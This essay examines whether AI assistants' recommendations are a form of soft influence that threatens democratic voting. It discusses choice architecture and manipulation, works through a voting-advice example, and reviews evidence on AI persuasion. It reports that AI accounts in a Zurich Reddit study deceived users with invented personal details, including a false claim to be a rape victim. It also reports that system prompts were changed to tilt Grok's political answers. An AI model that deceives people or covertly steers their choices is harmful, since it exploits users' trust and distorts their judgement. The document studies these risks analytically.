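# AI Recommendations as Soft Influence: Do They Threaten Democratic Decision-Making?

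## How a recommendation can steer a choice

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People use assistants to look things up and draft letters, and they also ask them which laptop to buy, which pension fund to join and which party to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (October 2026), published while voting in the US midterm elections was under way, described voters who were asking AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to support.

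A search engine returns links for the reader to compare, but an AI assistant usually compares the options itself and gives a short answer, often marking one option as the best. The company that trains or runs the assistant, its provider, can change how it answers, and so could steer what people choose without threats, bans or lies. This can be called soft influence, which means changing what people choose by selecting, ordering, describing or recommending options while leaving every option open. For example, a voter who gets a slanted answer can still vote for anyone on the ballot. Some people conclude that there is little to worry about, while others see a form of power that ordinary safeguards against force and fraud do not cover.

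### Coercion, persuasion and what lies between

Philosophers have long distinguished the ways one person can influence another, of which coercion is the harshest. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The standard example is a robber who demands your money or your life. A threat proposes to make you worse off if you refuse, whereas an offer proposes to make you better off if you accept, and many theorists hold that offers do not coerce. An assistant that recommends a party makes no threat, and a voter who ignores the recommendation loses nothing.

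Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. For example, a friend might try to persuade you to take the earlier train by showing you in the timetable that the later one misses your connection. You can read the timetable yourself and still disagree.

Manipulation is harder to define, but it is roughly influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, as when a relative makes you feel guilty so that you will come home for the holidays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds that each family misses clear cases. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become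 aware of. This definition fits a concealed sales trick but fits nagging poorly, because people notice when they are being nagged. The philosopher Joseph Raz's contrast between coercion and manipulation matters more for recommendations. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If Raz is right, leaving every option open does not show that an influence is harmless.

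In behavioural economics, the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing is called choice architecture. An official who lays out a ballot paper is a choice architect, whether or not she thinks of herself as one. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and they add that it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, while banning junk food does not because it removes an option.

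One kind of nudge is the default, the option a person gets without making an active choice, such as a newsletter subscription whose box is already ticked on an online form. In *Beyond nudges*, Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) count defaults among the most powerful tools a choice architect has. They argue that people keep their freedom of choice when they recognise a default as somebody's recommendation, but that a default impinges on liberty when it works because people do not know they have a choice or because switching costs too much.

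These categories overlap. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon gives its survival rate as 90% than when she gives its fatality rate as 10%. This framing is a nudge, and philosophers disagree about whether it is also manipulation. A few writers would even call some nudges coercive. Kiener cites an argument that mirrors inside shopping carts, meant to make shoppers conscious of their weight, could shame some people enough to count as coercion.

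An assistant's recommendation can likewise influence a user in several ways at once. It persuades when it gives reasons and the user checks them, and it nudges when the user takes the first option because it came first. If the order reflects a payment that the user does not know about, the recommendation is manipulation under the hidden-influence definition. For a user in a hurry, the top option also works much like a default, because she ends up with it if she thinks no further.

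### Where an answer can lean

An AI assistant's recommendation can have a tilt, meaning a systematic lean towards some options, even if every sentence in it is true and whether or not anyone intended it. The tilt can enter at six points: the options included, their order, the criteria and their weights, the framing, the omissions, and the verdict.

An assistant cannot usefully name every pension fund on the market, so it names a few. Johnson and colleagues suggest four or five options as a reasonable starting point, because a longer list raises the chance of a good match but also takes more effort to search. Shortening the list helps the user, but it also determines which funds she will never consider. Even a sensible rule for inclusion has this effect. Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, compares a voter's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates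 and ranks them by how well they match. According to smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026), its description of its method, candidates must answer every question to appear in the recommendation. The rule is public and easy to defend, but a candidate who skips one question is left out of the ranking for a reason that may have nothing to do with her politics.

An assistant that offers several options has to put one first. The reader of a written list can see the other options, but if the assistant replies aloud or in a single sentence, the first option may get almost all the attention.

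A recommendation can also steer a choice through the criteria it uses to compare options. Comparing laptops by price favours different machines from comparing them by battery life, and comparing parties by their economic plans favours different parties from comparing them by their climate plans. Johnson and colleagues note that shoppers commonly screen products on a few attributes before comparing those that remain, so a display that makes one attribute easy to compare strengthens the preference for products that do well on it. They add that product recommendation systems can predictably influence choices in this way, and also through the other products shown beside the recommended one.

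Framing can change people's answers through wording alone. In a survey experiment from the 1940s, 54% of one half of the sample wanted to forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of the other half would not allow them, although the two answers mean the same thing. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) recounts that experiment and tests for the same effect among 31,112 users of a voting advice application for the Dutch city of Utrecht. The researchers reworded 16 of the tool's 30 statements. Some users, for example, read that the city should allow the most polluting cars into the centre, and others that it should ban them. The wording shifted the answers, especially among users with less education and less interest in politics. An AI assistant that asks a user a few questions before advising her faces the same problem, since its advice depends on her answers.

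An answer can steer a choice by omitting facts about the options it names. A summary of a party's programme might report its tax cut but not the spending cut that pays for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that entirely accurate information can manipulate people through selection alone. It gives the mild example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste.

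The recommendation ends with a verdict, such as "best for you", that depends on all the earlier decisions. A user who reads only the verdict sees none of them. The words "for you" also imply that the AI compared the options by her own standards.

### A worked example

Voting advice applications publish their formulas, so the effect of each decision shows up in simple arithmetic. A common formula appears in the work of Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, who tested Google's Gemini as an adviser to German voters:

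score of party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. The formula multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero and disagreement lowers it, so the party with the highest score is the best match.

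Atkinson and Saproza use three issues, each on a scale from 1 to 11. On taxes, 1 stands for lower taxes and fewer social services, and 11 for the reverse. On immigration, 1 means making it easier and 11 means restricting it. On climate, 1 puts the fight against climate change first and 11 puts economic growth first. Take an invented voter and two invented parties:

| | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Score with equal weights | Score with immigration doubled |
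|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 6 | 4 | 8 | | |
| Party A | 6 | 7 | 8 | −3 | −6 |
| Party B | 8 | 4 | 10 | −4 | −4 |

Party A agrees with the voter exactly on taxes and climate but is three points away on immigration. With every weight at 1, its score is −(0 + 3 + 0) = −3. Party B agrees exactly on immigration but is two points away on each of the other issues, so it scores −(2 + 0 + 2) = −4. Party A is "best". Doubling the weight on immigration lowers Party A's score to −(0 + 2 × 3 + 0) = −6 but leaves Party B's at −4, because Party B agrees with the voter on that issue. Party B is now "best", although the parties' positions, the voter's opinions and every stated fact are unchanged. Any immigration weight above four-thirds puts Party B ahead.

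The other points of entry can also change which party is recommended. If the weights are equal again and climate is left out of the comparison, A scores −3 and B scores −2, so B wins. If a Party C with positions of 6, 5 and 8 is added, it beats both with a score of −1. An answer that compared only A and B could describe both without error and still recommend a party that suits the voter less than C.

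The way a tool measures distance can also change which party it recommends. Until 2025, as smartvote's *Voting recommendation* explains, the Swiss tool used Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It now adds up the plain differences, as in the formula above. With equal weights, Euclidean distance puts Party A 3 points from the voter and Party B √(4 + 4), or about 2.83, points away, which makes B the better match. Squaring gives more weight to one large disagreement than to two modest ones. Whether the large one should count for more depends on what the voter values.

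The verdict "A is best for you" also omits how narrowly Party A beat Party B. Smartvote turns distance into a percentage by dividing it by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 100%. By that method, with equal weights, the voter agrees 90% with Party A and 87% with Party B.

Real tools behave like the toy example. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) recalculated the advice that users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch tool, would have received under other spatial models. Most would have received different advice. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) tested the choice of statements. It used 1,000 Belgian citizens' answers to 50 policy statements, which political scientists had written for a Belgian tool, to simulate 500,000 versions of the tool, each with 36 of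 the statements chosen at random. Across these versions, the share of people advised to vote for the Christian democrats and their ally ranged from 5% to 32%.

Those are the extremes of half a million draws. The average was 16% with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so most versions fell between roughly 12% and 20%. The simulation measured advice, which people need not follow. Still, the selection of statements alone could move a party's share of that advice by several points, even though the designers had balanced the 50 statements across issues and the parties had accepted them. When Walgrave and colleagues weighted the statements by the attention each party's manifesto gave to the issue, the results varied even more.

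Voting advice applications let users set the weights themselves, a protection that an assistant may lack. The German Wahl-O-Mat counts a statement twice if the user marks it as important, according to *Rechenmodell* (2022), the calculation sheet from bpb, the federal agency that runs the tool. Smartvote lets the user double or halve the weight of a question. Someone who tells an assistant only that she cares about taxes, immigration and the climate has not supplied any weights. The assistant's answer will still reflect some weighting, and she has no formula that would show her what it is.

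### Best by whose standard

An option can be optimal only relative to a criterion. In the example, Party A is optimal under one set of weights and Party B under another, and no further fact about the parties would settle which is better. A claim that one option is simply the best therefore relies on a criterion that a person or a training process has supplied.

Thaler and Sunstein illustrate this with an invented character, Carolyn, who directs food services for a city's schools and discovers that the placement of dishes changes what children eat. Friends propose five ways to use this power. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, arrange it at random, try to reproduce what the children would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. The children see the same menu in every case. Reproducing the children's own choices may be impossible,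 though it sounds the most respectful option, because if what they pick depends on the display, there may be no prior choice to reproduce. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is neutral, and that a choice architect may as well help people, so long as they end up better off by their own judgement.

Others deny that an influence is acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a packed subway train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The general jostling does not excuse him. Similarly, an assistant has to put some party first, but that does not entitle its provider to put a favourite there.

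The danger in a recommendation depends on whose criteria it follows. If a voter states her own priorities and the assistant applies them faithfully, it is looking up facts and doing arithmetic for her. If the provider ranks the options to serve its own political or commercial aims while she believes the ranking serves hers, the words "best for you" turn her vote to the provider's purpose. A provider that sincerely tries to guide users towards good government falls somewhere between the two. This is harder to defend than guiding children towards healthy food in a school canteen, because most people agree that children should be healthy, but voters disagree about what good government is and use elections to settle the disagreement. A canteen manager also sets out one counter for everybody, whereas an assistant can arrange a different one for each user. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this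 hypernudging when data systems keep personalising and updating the arrangement.

### Who or what causes the tilt

A provider can deliberately slant its assistant's answers. The best-known accusation concerns Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok's political answers had moved to the right, and Fortune (2025) quoted a computer programmer who traced the shift to a change in the system prompt, the instructions a provider gives a model before each conversation. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. It concluded, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, that xAI's changes had favoured conservative positions, sometimes directly after Musk complained. xAI says it aims for political neutrality, and Musk had earlier accused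 Grok of "parroting legacy media". Critics may therefore see bias in a change that the provider describes as correcting bias.

An outsider can also tilt an assistant's recommendations by shaping its sources. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a party, a company or a foreign government could publish large numbers of pages praising one candidate's record, written so that a search will find them and an assistant will summarise them. This can happen without the provider's knowledge. If the outsider paid the provider for a better ranking, the provider would be tilting the recommendations deliberately.

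Finally, training can tilt recommendations without anyone intending it. A model learns from vast amounts of text and then, often, from people who rate its answers, and both carry opinions and values. Atkinson and Saproza consider the effect of such values on party recommendations "all but impossible to trace". A model's training data also ends at a certain date, so without a web search an assistant can miss promises that a party made during the campaign. Thaler and Sunstein describe a case of unintended influence outside computing. Employers who pay staff every two weeks for their own convenience also lead them to save more, because two months a year include a third pay cheque.

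The user sees the same sentence whether the provider deliberately favours an option, an outsider has planted pages to promote it, or the system has a bias that the provider has not discovered. A rule against deliberate favouritism would not prevent the second or third case, so those need different remedies.

Some theorists hold that control over what AI assistants recommend is a new kind of power, and that it threatens democracy even when everything the assistants say is true and people can still choose any option. Sceptics answer that the influence is small, because advice that people are free to ignore seldom changes how they vote. Others hold that good advice strengthens democracy by helping people who know little about politics find the party that shares their views.

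## The case that control over recommendations is a distinct power

Most theorists who see a new kind of power in recommendations began with search engines, social media feeds and targeted advertising, years before AI assistants became common. They argue that a company can steer large numbers of people by arranging what each of them sees, and that rules against force and fraud do little to restrain it. Some think the harm is to individuals, whose judgement the company bypasses, while others think it lies in how power is distributed across society.

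### From the speed hump to the satnav

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, starts by distinguishing automated decisions from automated recommendations. A lender's software may approve or refuse a loan by itself, whereas a search engine or navigation app suggests options that its software has identified as "optimal" and leaves the decision to the user. Yeung counts these suggestions as nudges, but thinks they are far stronger than the ones governments had been trying.

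She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which compels the driver to do anything. The hump treats every vehicle alike, so it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, and it acts on only one or two vehicles at a time. Google Maps tracks the car's position and the traffic around it. If the driver ignores a turn, the app calculates a new route from the car's current position and keeps giving directions.

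Yeung describes three feedback loops that keep a hypernudge adjusting. The system changes what it shows a person as her behaviour and surroundings change. It sends data about her back to the designer, who can store them and put them to other uses. It also adjusts her display to trends among its other users. Theorists of regulation hold that any system of control has to set a standard, gather information and change behaviour. A speed limit divides these tasks among a legislature, a camera and a court. A hypernudge combines all three in one system, which a private company can revise whenever it likes. When Yeung wrote, Facebook typically changed its News Feed ranking formula two or three times a week.

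Personalisation also makes the influence harder to discuss in public. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of warning labels on sugary drinks. When everyone sees the same label, people can argue about whether it should be there. If an AI system shows the warning to one shopper and not to her neighbour, they have no shared experience to argue about. In the extreme case, people share only a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus thinks would give the public as little control as a cookie banner does.

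AI assistants only partly fit Yeung's description. An assistant can adapt its advice to what a user has told it and revise it when she objects, much as the navigation app reroutes a driver. But a provider could also bias its assistant's advice in the same direction for every user, which would be an ordinary nudge on a very large scale. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano doubts that secrecy or surveillance sets algorithms apart. He points out that he also doesn't know how advertisers devise the television commercials he sees or why a bookseller displays certain titles, and that canvassers have long kept notes on the voters they visit. He accepts that the amount of data, the precision of the targeting and the speed are new. Those are differences of degree, so the claim that control over recommendations is a distinct kind of power has to rest on more than personalisation.

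### Influence that people stop noticing

People may lose sight of the systems that advise them. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) discusses adaptive choice architectures, his term for displays that change with each user. He borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone hammering attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it fails. Similarly, people who are used to a phone attend to the messages and maps rather than the phone itself. Designers want this. Susser quotes Don Norman, who wrote that "tools should be noticed only when they break".

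The fitness app Garmin Connect shows how a seller can exploit such habits. When the app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One item was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, but a user who took the list for health advice had no reason to look for a sales pitch in it.

People can see an assistant's answer, but not how the assistant selected and weighed the information behind it. Yeung similarly argues that search results can deceive people by leaving out relevant information, and that people have almost no way of detecting the omission. A reader given a shortlist of three pension funds can check the claims made about each, but nothing in the list indicates that a fourth was left out.

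Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) build a general account of manipulation on this kind of concealment. In *Online Manipulation*, they define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Their work was partly a response to a news report that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless". They argue that, beyond any financial loss, hidden influence harms people by leading them to act on reasons they have had no chance to examine, which makes their choices less their own. They conclude that online manipulation also threatens liberal democracy, which rests on respect for people's capacity to choose for themselves.

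Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that manipulation does. If they are right, counting hidden influences does not measure how much autonomy people have lost.

### From one user to an electorate

All these complaints concern what a company does to a single user. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, call such objections interactional and find them weaker than critics suppose. They examine systems that collect people's data and use AI to target them with content such as advertisements and news feeds. They concede to sceptics that an online advertisement has only a small chance of changing any given person's behaviour, and that people are harder to sway when more is at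 stake. They add that a voter who does change her vote loses little personally, because one vote almost never decides an election.

A structural objection concerns how all these interactions together arrange power, knowledge and resources. Benn and Lazar's main example is stochastic manipulation, influence that will probably fail on any one person but still moves a group. They point out that a shift of a few percentage points, or even a fraction of one, can be decisive in politics. A small number of people have therefore gained the means to move a population, even though the wrong to each voter may be slight. This objection is stronger because it holds even if individual users are shown to be hard to influence.

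Small effects can add up, as these invented figures show. Suppose 10 million people vote, and 2 million of them are undecided and ask the same assistant. If a tilt in its recommendations moves 1% of those 2 million from Party A to Party B, 20,000 votes switch. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap between the parties changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. The other 99% of the undecided voters could truthfully say that the tilt had not changed their vote.

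Benn and Lazar also describe a harm that occurs when the influence fails. People tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. Benn and Lazar compare this to living among the Cylons of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that look human and that a central controller can reprogramme at any time. Public trust would suffer even if nobody knew how many Cylons there were. The companies know how well their influence works, while everyone else has to guess.

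A tilt in recommendations also moves some people more than others. A default pension plan doesn't affect workers who have firmly decided against it, but it enrols those who never get round to choosing. Christiano reports that Amazon's book recommendations hardly affect him because he knows his field. He would be far easier to steer if he were gravely ill, frightened and short of time, and a private system were promoting the most expensive treatment to him. Many voters also have to decide with little information, because work and family leave them little time for politics.

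Christiano uses a simple model of two groups, Employers and Employees, to show how this produces inequality. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, so they pick up political knowledge without looking for it and share it with friends who are also Employers. Employees follow orders, and their work teaches them little about how the political system affects their interests. Employers are therefore better at spotting misleading messages, and richer people also pay for most political communication. Two citizens with equal votes can then have unequal power, because one can send persuasive messages and resist them while the other can do neither. Christiano also worries that manipulation harms public deliberation by leaving people with a poorer understanding of one another's interests.

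He calls all this "extremely speculative". The model identifies who would be most exposed to tilted recommendations but does not show that any recommendations are tilted. A reliable assistant might also give his Employees the easy access to information that they lack.

### The argument in premises

Together, these ideas support the following argument about AI assistants:

1. People increasingly leave the search for options, and the comparison between them, to assistants. (Empirical)
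2. Whoever sets the recommendation can move some of the people who would otherwise waver. (Empirical)
3. Doing so takes no threat, ban or false statement, so it does not trigger the usual safeguards against coercion and fraud. (Empirical, and partly a question of law)
4. A few providers serve very many people, so large numbers of voters share the same errors and tilts. (Empirical)
5. Democratic decisions draw their authority from citizens' own judgement. (Normative)
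6. A power to shift that judgement on a large scale is legitimate only if citizens have authorised it. (Normative)
7. Citizens have given no such authorisation, and accepting a provider's terms of service does not amount to one. (Partly empirical, partly normative)

Therefore providers hold an unauthorised power over democratic decisions.

Koralus gives a reason to expect people to delegate more to AI. As people face more choices, those who refuse help from AI will have to compete with those who accept it, and may end up ineffective. Ignoring AI advice can therefore put people at a disadvantage even when they are free to ignore it. Koralus calls the result "autocomplete for life".

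A tilted recommendation can involve a false statement. If a provider secretly ranks parties to suit itself and its assistant tells a voter that one party is "best for you", that statement is arguably false, and a rule against deception might cover it.

The number of providers matters because separate errors can cancel out. If the 2 million undecided voters in the earlier example were divided equally among ten assistants, and each assistant leaned towards A or B at random, independently of the others, the gap between the parties would typically change by 4,000 × √10, or about 12,600 votes, instead of 40,000. But the leans may not be independent. Koralus notes that models trained on the same data can be highly correlated, in which case an outsider who had learned to exploit one could also exploit the rest.

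Experiments cannot settle the normative premises. Someone who values elections only as a peaceful way to replace governments may not care how voters reach their opinions. Even the critics start from different values, Christiano from the principle that citizens should have equal political power, and Susser and his co-authors from individual autonomy. The demand for authorisation is the most contestable step, because voters have long taken advice from unions, churches and newspapers that no electorate appointed. Critics have to explain why assistants are different, and the answer depends on two empirical questions: how many people assistants reach and how hard it is to detect bias in their recommendations.

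The usual answer to a demand for authorisation, that users agreed to the terms, is weak. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. Benn and Lazar add that consent carries little moral weight when people have no reasonable alternative, as when the only way to avoid profiling is to stay off the internet. Even perfect consent would cover only the user, and not the other people who will live under the government she helps to elect.

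### A power that nobody needs to use

Even if every provider behaved well and no assistant favoured any political party, philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US Republican Party) would still see a problem, because they understand freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order that the slave dislikes, but the slave is still unfree because everything depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, freedom requires what Pettit calls antipower, a reciprocal power over those who govern one's life.

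A provider can rewrite the instructions its assistant follows when answering political questions, as xAI did with Grok, and users may find out only if they notice a change or a journalist investigates. Providers do not act with complete impunity, because users who find out can switch to another assistant and a scandal can hurt the company. Pettit's definition allows for degrees of domination, and these checks reduce it, but the company still decides how its assistant will answer voters.

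Benn and Lazar reason similarly about surveillance. Uber once had a display called God View that showed where everyone using the service was, and its chief executive would turn it on as a party trick. They argue that a society in which some people can watch others like this is less free and less equal, even though being watched makes little practical difference to most people.

The domination argument requires that tilting an assistant can influence people, since otherwise the provider has no capacity to interfere by that means. The argument also has to count a tilted recommendation as interference, and Yeung shows why liberals find this difficult. A gunman plainly interferes with his victim's choices, but someone who takes the last seat at a bar does not, even though he leaves others with fewer options. A provider that secretly ranks political parties to suit itself seems closer to interfering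 than the person at the bar. An accidental tilt is harder to classify, though a provider that discovers one can choose whether to correct it.

### Influence in the open

A provider may not make such influence acceptable just by announcing it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that people often manipulate others in plain view. He takes one case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty. She cancels, though she may see what he is doing. In another of Klenk's cases, an expert in online marketing is about to turn thirty and doesn't plan to have children. She knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but she begins to doubt her plans anyway.

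Klenk also objects to what the hidden-influence definition implies. Under it, a car dealer's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it, so whether the dealer has manipulated anyone depends on how alert the buyer is. This puts part of the responsibility on the victim and encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively when she tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether her method reveals any reasons he may have for it. Whether an assistant's designers manipulate users therefore depends on why they chose a particular order or wording. They do if they put an option first only because people tend to pick the first option, even if a notice on the screen says so, but not if they put it first because that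 helps users see why it suits them. The definition covers much ordinary selling and many of the ways parents handle small children, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. Benn and Lazar also deny that manipulation must be covert, since many mental shortcuts mislead even people who know about them.

Secrecy still matters, because people cannot resist or correct what they do not know about, but disclosure would not remove every objection. Yeung imagines Facebook telling users that it designed their feeds to "encourage you to favour the views of political candidates favoured by Facebook". Users who disliked this could leave, and those who stayed might count as having agreed to it. She doubts the agreement would mean much, because in practice people do not read such notices. If everyone did read the notice, the deception would end, but Facebook would keep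 its power over the votes of those who stayed.

### If somebody has to arrange the options

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), which Koralus quotes, Sunstein replies to critics of nudging that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable". An employer's pension form, for example, has to enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose, and even a form that makes them choose lists one answer first. Sunstein has since suggested that AI could improve nudges by fitting them to individuals.

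Koralus agrees that people need some defaults, because nobody has time to consider every choice, but he denies that somebody must therefore design them. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their street layouts urban planning would make the term meaningless. He adds that framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, so for many choices the wording makes little difference. Sunstein also doubts that acting and failing to act really differ. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs that distinction, because there are many things it may not do and must therefore leave alone.

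The comparison with old cities does not help much with AI assistants, because a company trains each model and can retrain it. The limits Sunstein himself places on nudging are more useful to the critics. He rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as entrenching the current government or helping powerful private groups. So even he does not accept every nudge just because some nudging is unavoidable.

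Koralus fears that nudging on the scale of AI could become "soft totalitarianism", in which a small group shapes the context of everyone's decisions. Such a system would also stop a society from learning. Markets and sciences improve because many people try different things and respond to the results, but people who make every decision through one central system see only the options its model of the world includes. He wants assistants to work instead like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions the student has overlooked and leaves the conclusion to her. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning), in which a person would keep her judgement, by her own standards, whichever other relevant questions she considered.

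For instance, someone ordering dinner in a hurry may be about to choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby when she sees a banner showing the most popular dish in the area. Afraid of missing out, she orders that instead. The banner may be accurate, and she is still free to order the fish, but she would not make the same choice if she thought about it for a few minutes. With the undecided voter in the earlier example, an assistant on Koralus's model would ask whether immigration mattered more to her than taxes and the climate, and point out that Party B would come first if it did, rather than tell her that Party A was best for her.

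Someone still has to choose the questions, and Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own opinions guide which ones she explores with a student. An assistant that always asked about crime and never about housing could sway a voter without recommending a candidate. Under his design, users would therefore also own their assistants, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing assistants and sets of questions. A provider could then slant the questions only for people who had chosen its set, and those people could switch to another.

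## Two replies: influence is limited, and good advice helps voters

The case against the providers depends on recommendations influencing people. Many researchers who study political persuasion think AI will sway few voters, whoever controls it. Other writers hope it will sway many, mostly for the better, because an assistant can tell people who know little about politics which party shares their views. The two replies are hard to combine, because if voters ignore bad advice as part of ignoring nearly all advice, good advice will not help them either.

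### Why persuading voters is hard

The sceptics accept that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Even if an opinion does change, it still has to turn into a vote.

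*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) replies to the many commentators who expected generative AI to flood the internet with false news. It argues that false news was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people saw very little of it. A small group of very active users seek it out, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. AI makes false stories easier to write, but it does not give people more time to read them, and most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. For misinformation to gain an advantage over reliable news, AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. The evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and the paper does not rule out worse effects elsewhere.

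Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply the same reasoning to elections. They call attention the "main bottleneck", since voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can take in. Voters who do see a message seldom change sides. Party loyalty often forms early in life and then shapes how people judge new information. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. In another study, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

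They also point out that long-term partners rarely convert each other, and ask why an AI companion should be more persuasive. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so there are few views to change.

Changing people's beliefs often fails to change their behaviour. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly alter how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Campaigns that urge people to eat better achieve little compared with making healthy food cheaper or more convenient. Simon and Altay use the food example to argue that fears of persuasion are exaggerated, but it also partly supports the critics. Making healthy food more convenient changes the choice architecture, or how options are arranged, and such changes may influence behaviour even when messages don't.

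The obstacles multiply, as some invented figures show. Suppose a campaign sends chatbot messages to 1 million voters. If 2% of them reply, 10% of those who reply change their minds, and half of those vote accordingly, the campaign gains

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1,000 votes,

or one for every thousand people it contacted. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain only another 1,000. But if 1 million voters went to an assistant and asked it whom to vote for, the 2% would become 100%, and the same rates at the later steps would yield 50,000 votes.

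### Strong in experiments, hard to find outside them

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was better at changing minds than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the result and asks why nobody can find the effects of AI persuasion in the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use such systems, so he reasons that elections and social media should show signs of their influence if they worked outside the laboratory.

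He finds no such signs in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operators had ChatGPT write replies.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have agreed to a long conversation, probably do not hold strong views on the topic, and trust the AI as a source. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to persuade people to listen.

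Failing to find an effect can rule out a large influence more easily than a small one. According to Tadepalli, polls in key midterm races were off by about four points. An error that large would hide a half-point shift, which can decide a close election. Also, OpenAI can report only the operations it has caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) more tentatively reaches a similar conclusion. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four levels: the median human, the median professional, the best humans, and the superhuman. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, deceiving people and directing their attention. Linch's best guess is that AI in September 2026 fell between the median human and the median professional. The experiments suggested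 the top of that range or above, but Linch gave more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion was achieving little in the world.

Other people cannot easily check an impression, and one case in the article is evidence against this one. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts used GPT-4o, now an old model, and seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. They also posted false personal details, and one claimed to be a rape victim. Researchers would not normally allow such deception in a laboratory, so laboratory experiments may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do. The case also suggests that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory when they are looking for arguments.

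### When the voter asks for advice

Tadepalli notes that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations, but he sets that possibility aside. He asks whether the experiments, which measure direct argument, predict real effects. His evidence therefore has little bearing on what a provider could achieve by choosing which options its assistant names and in what order.

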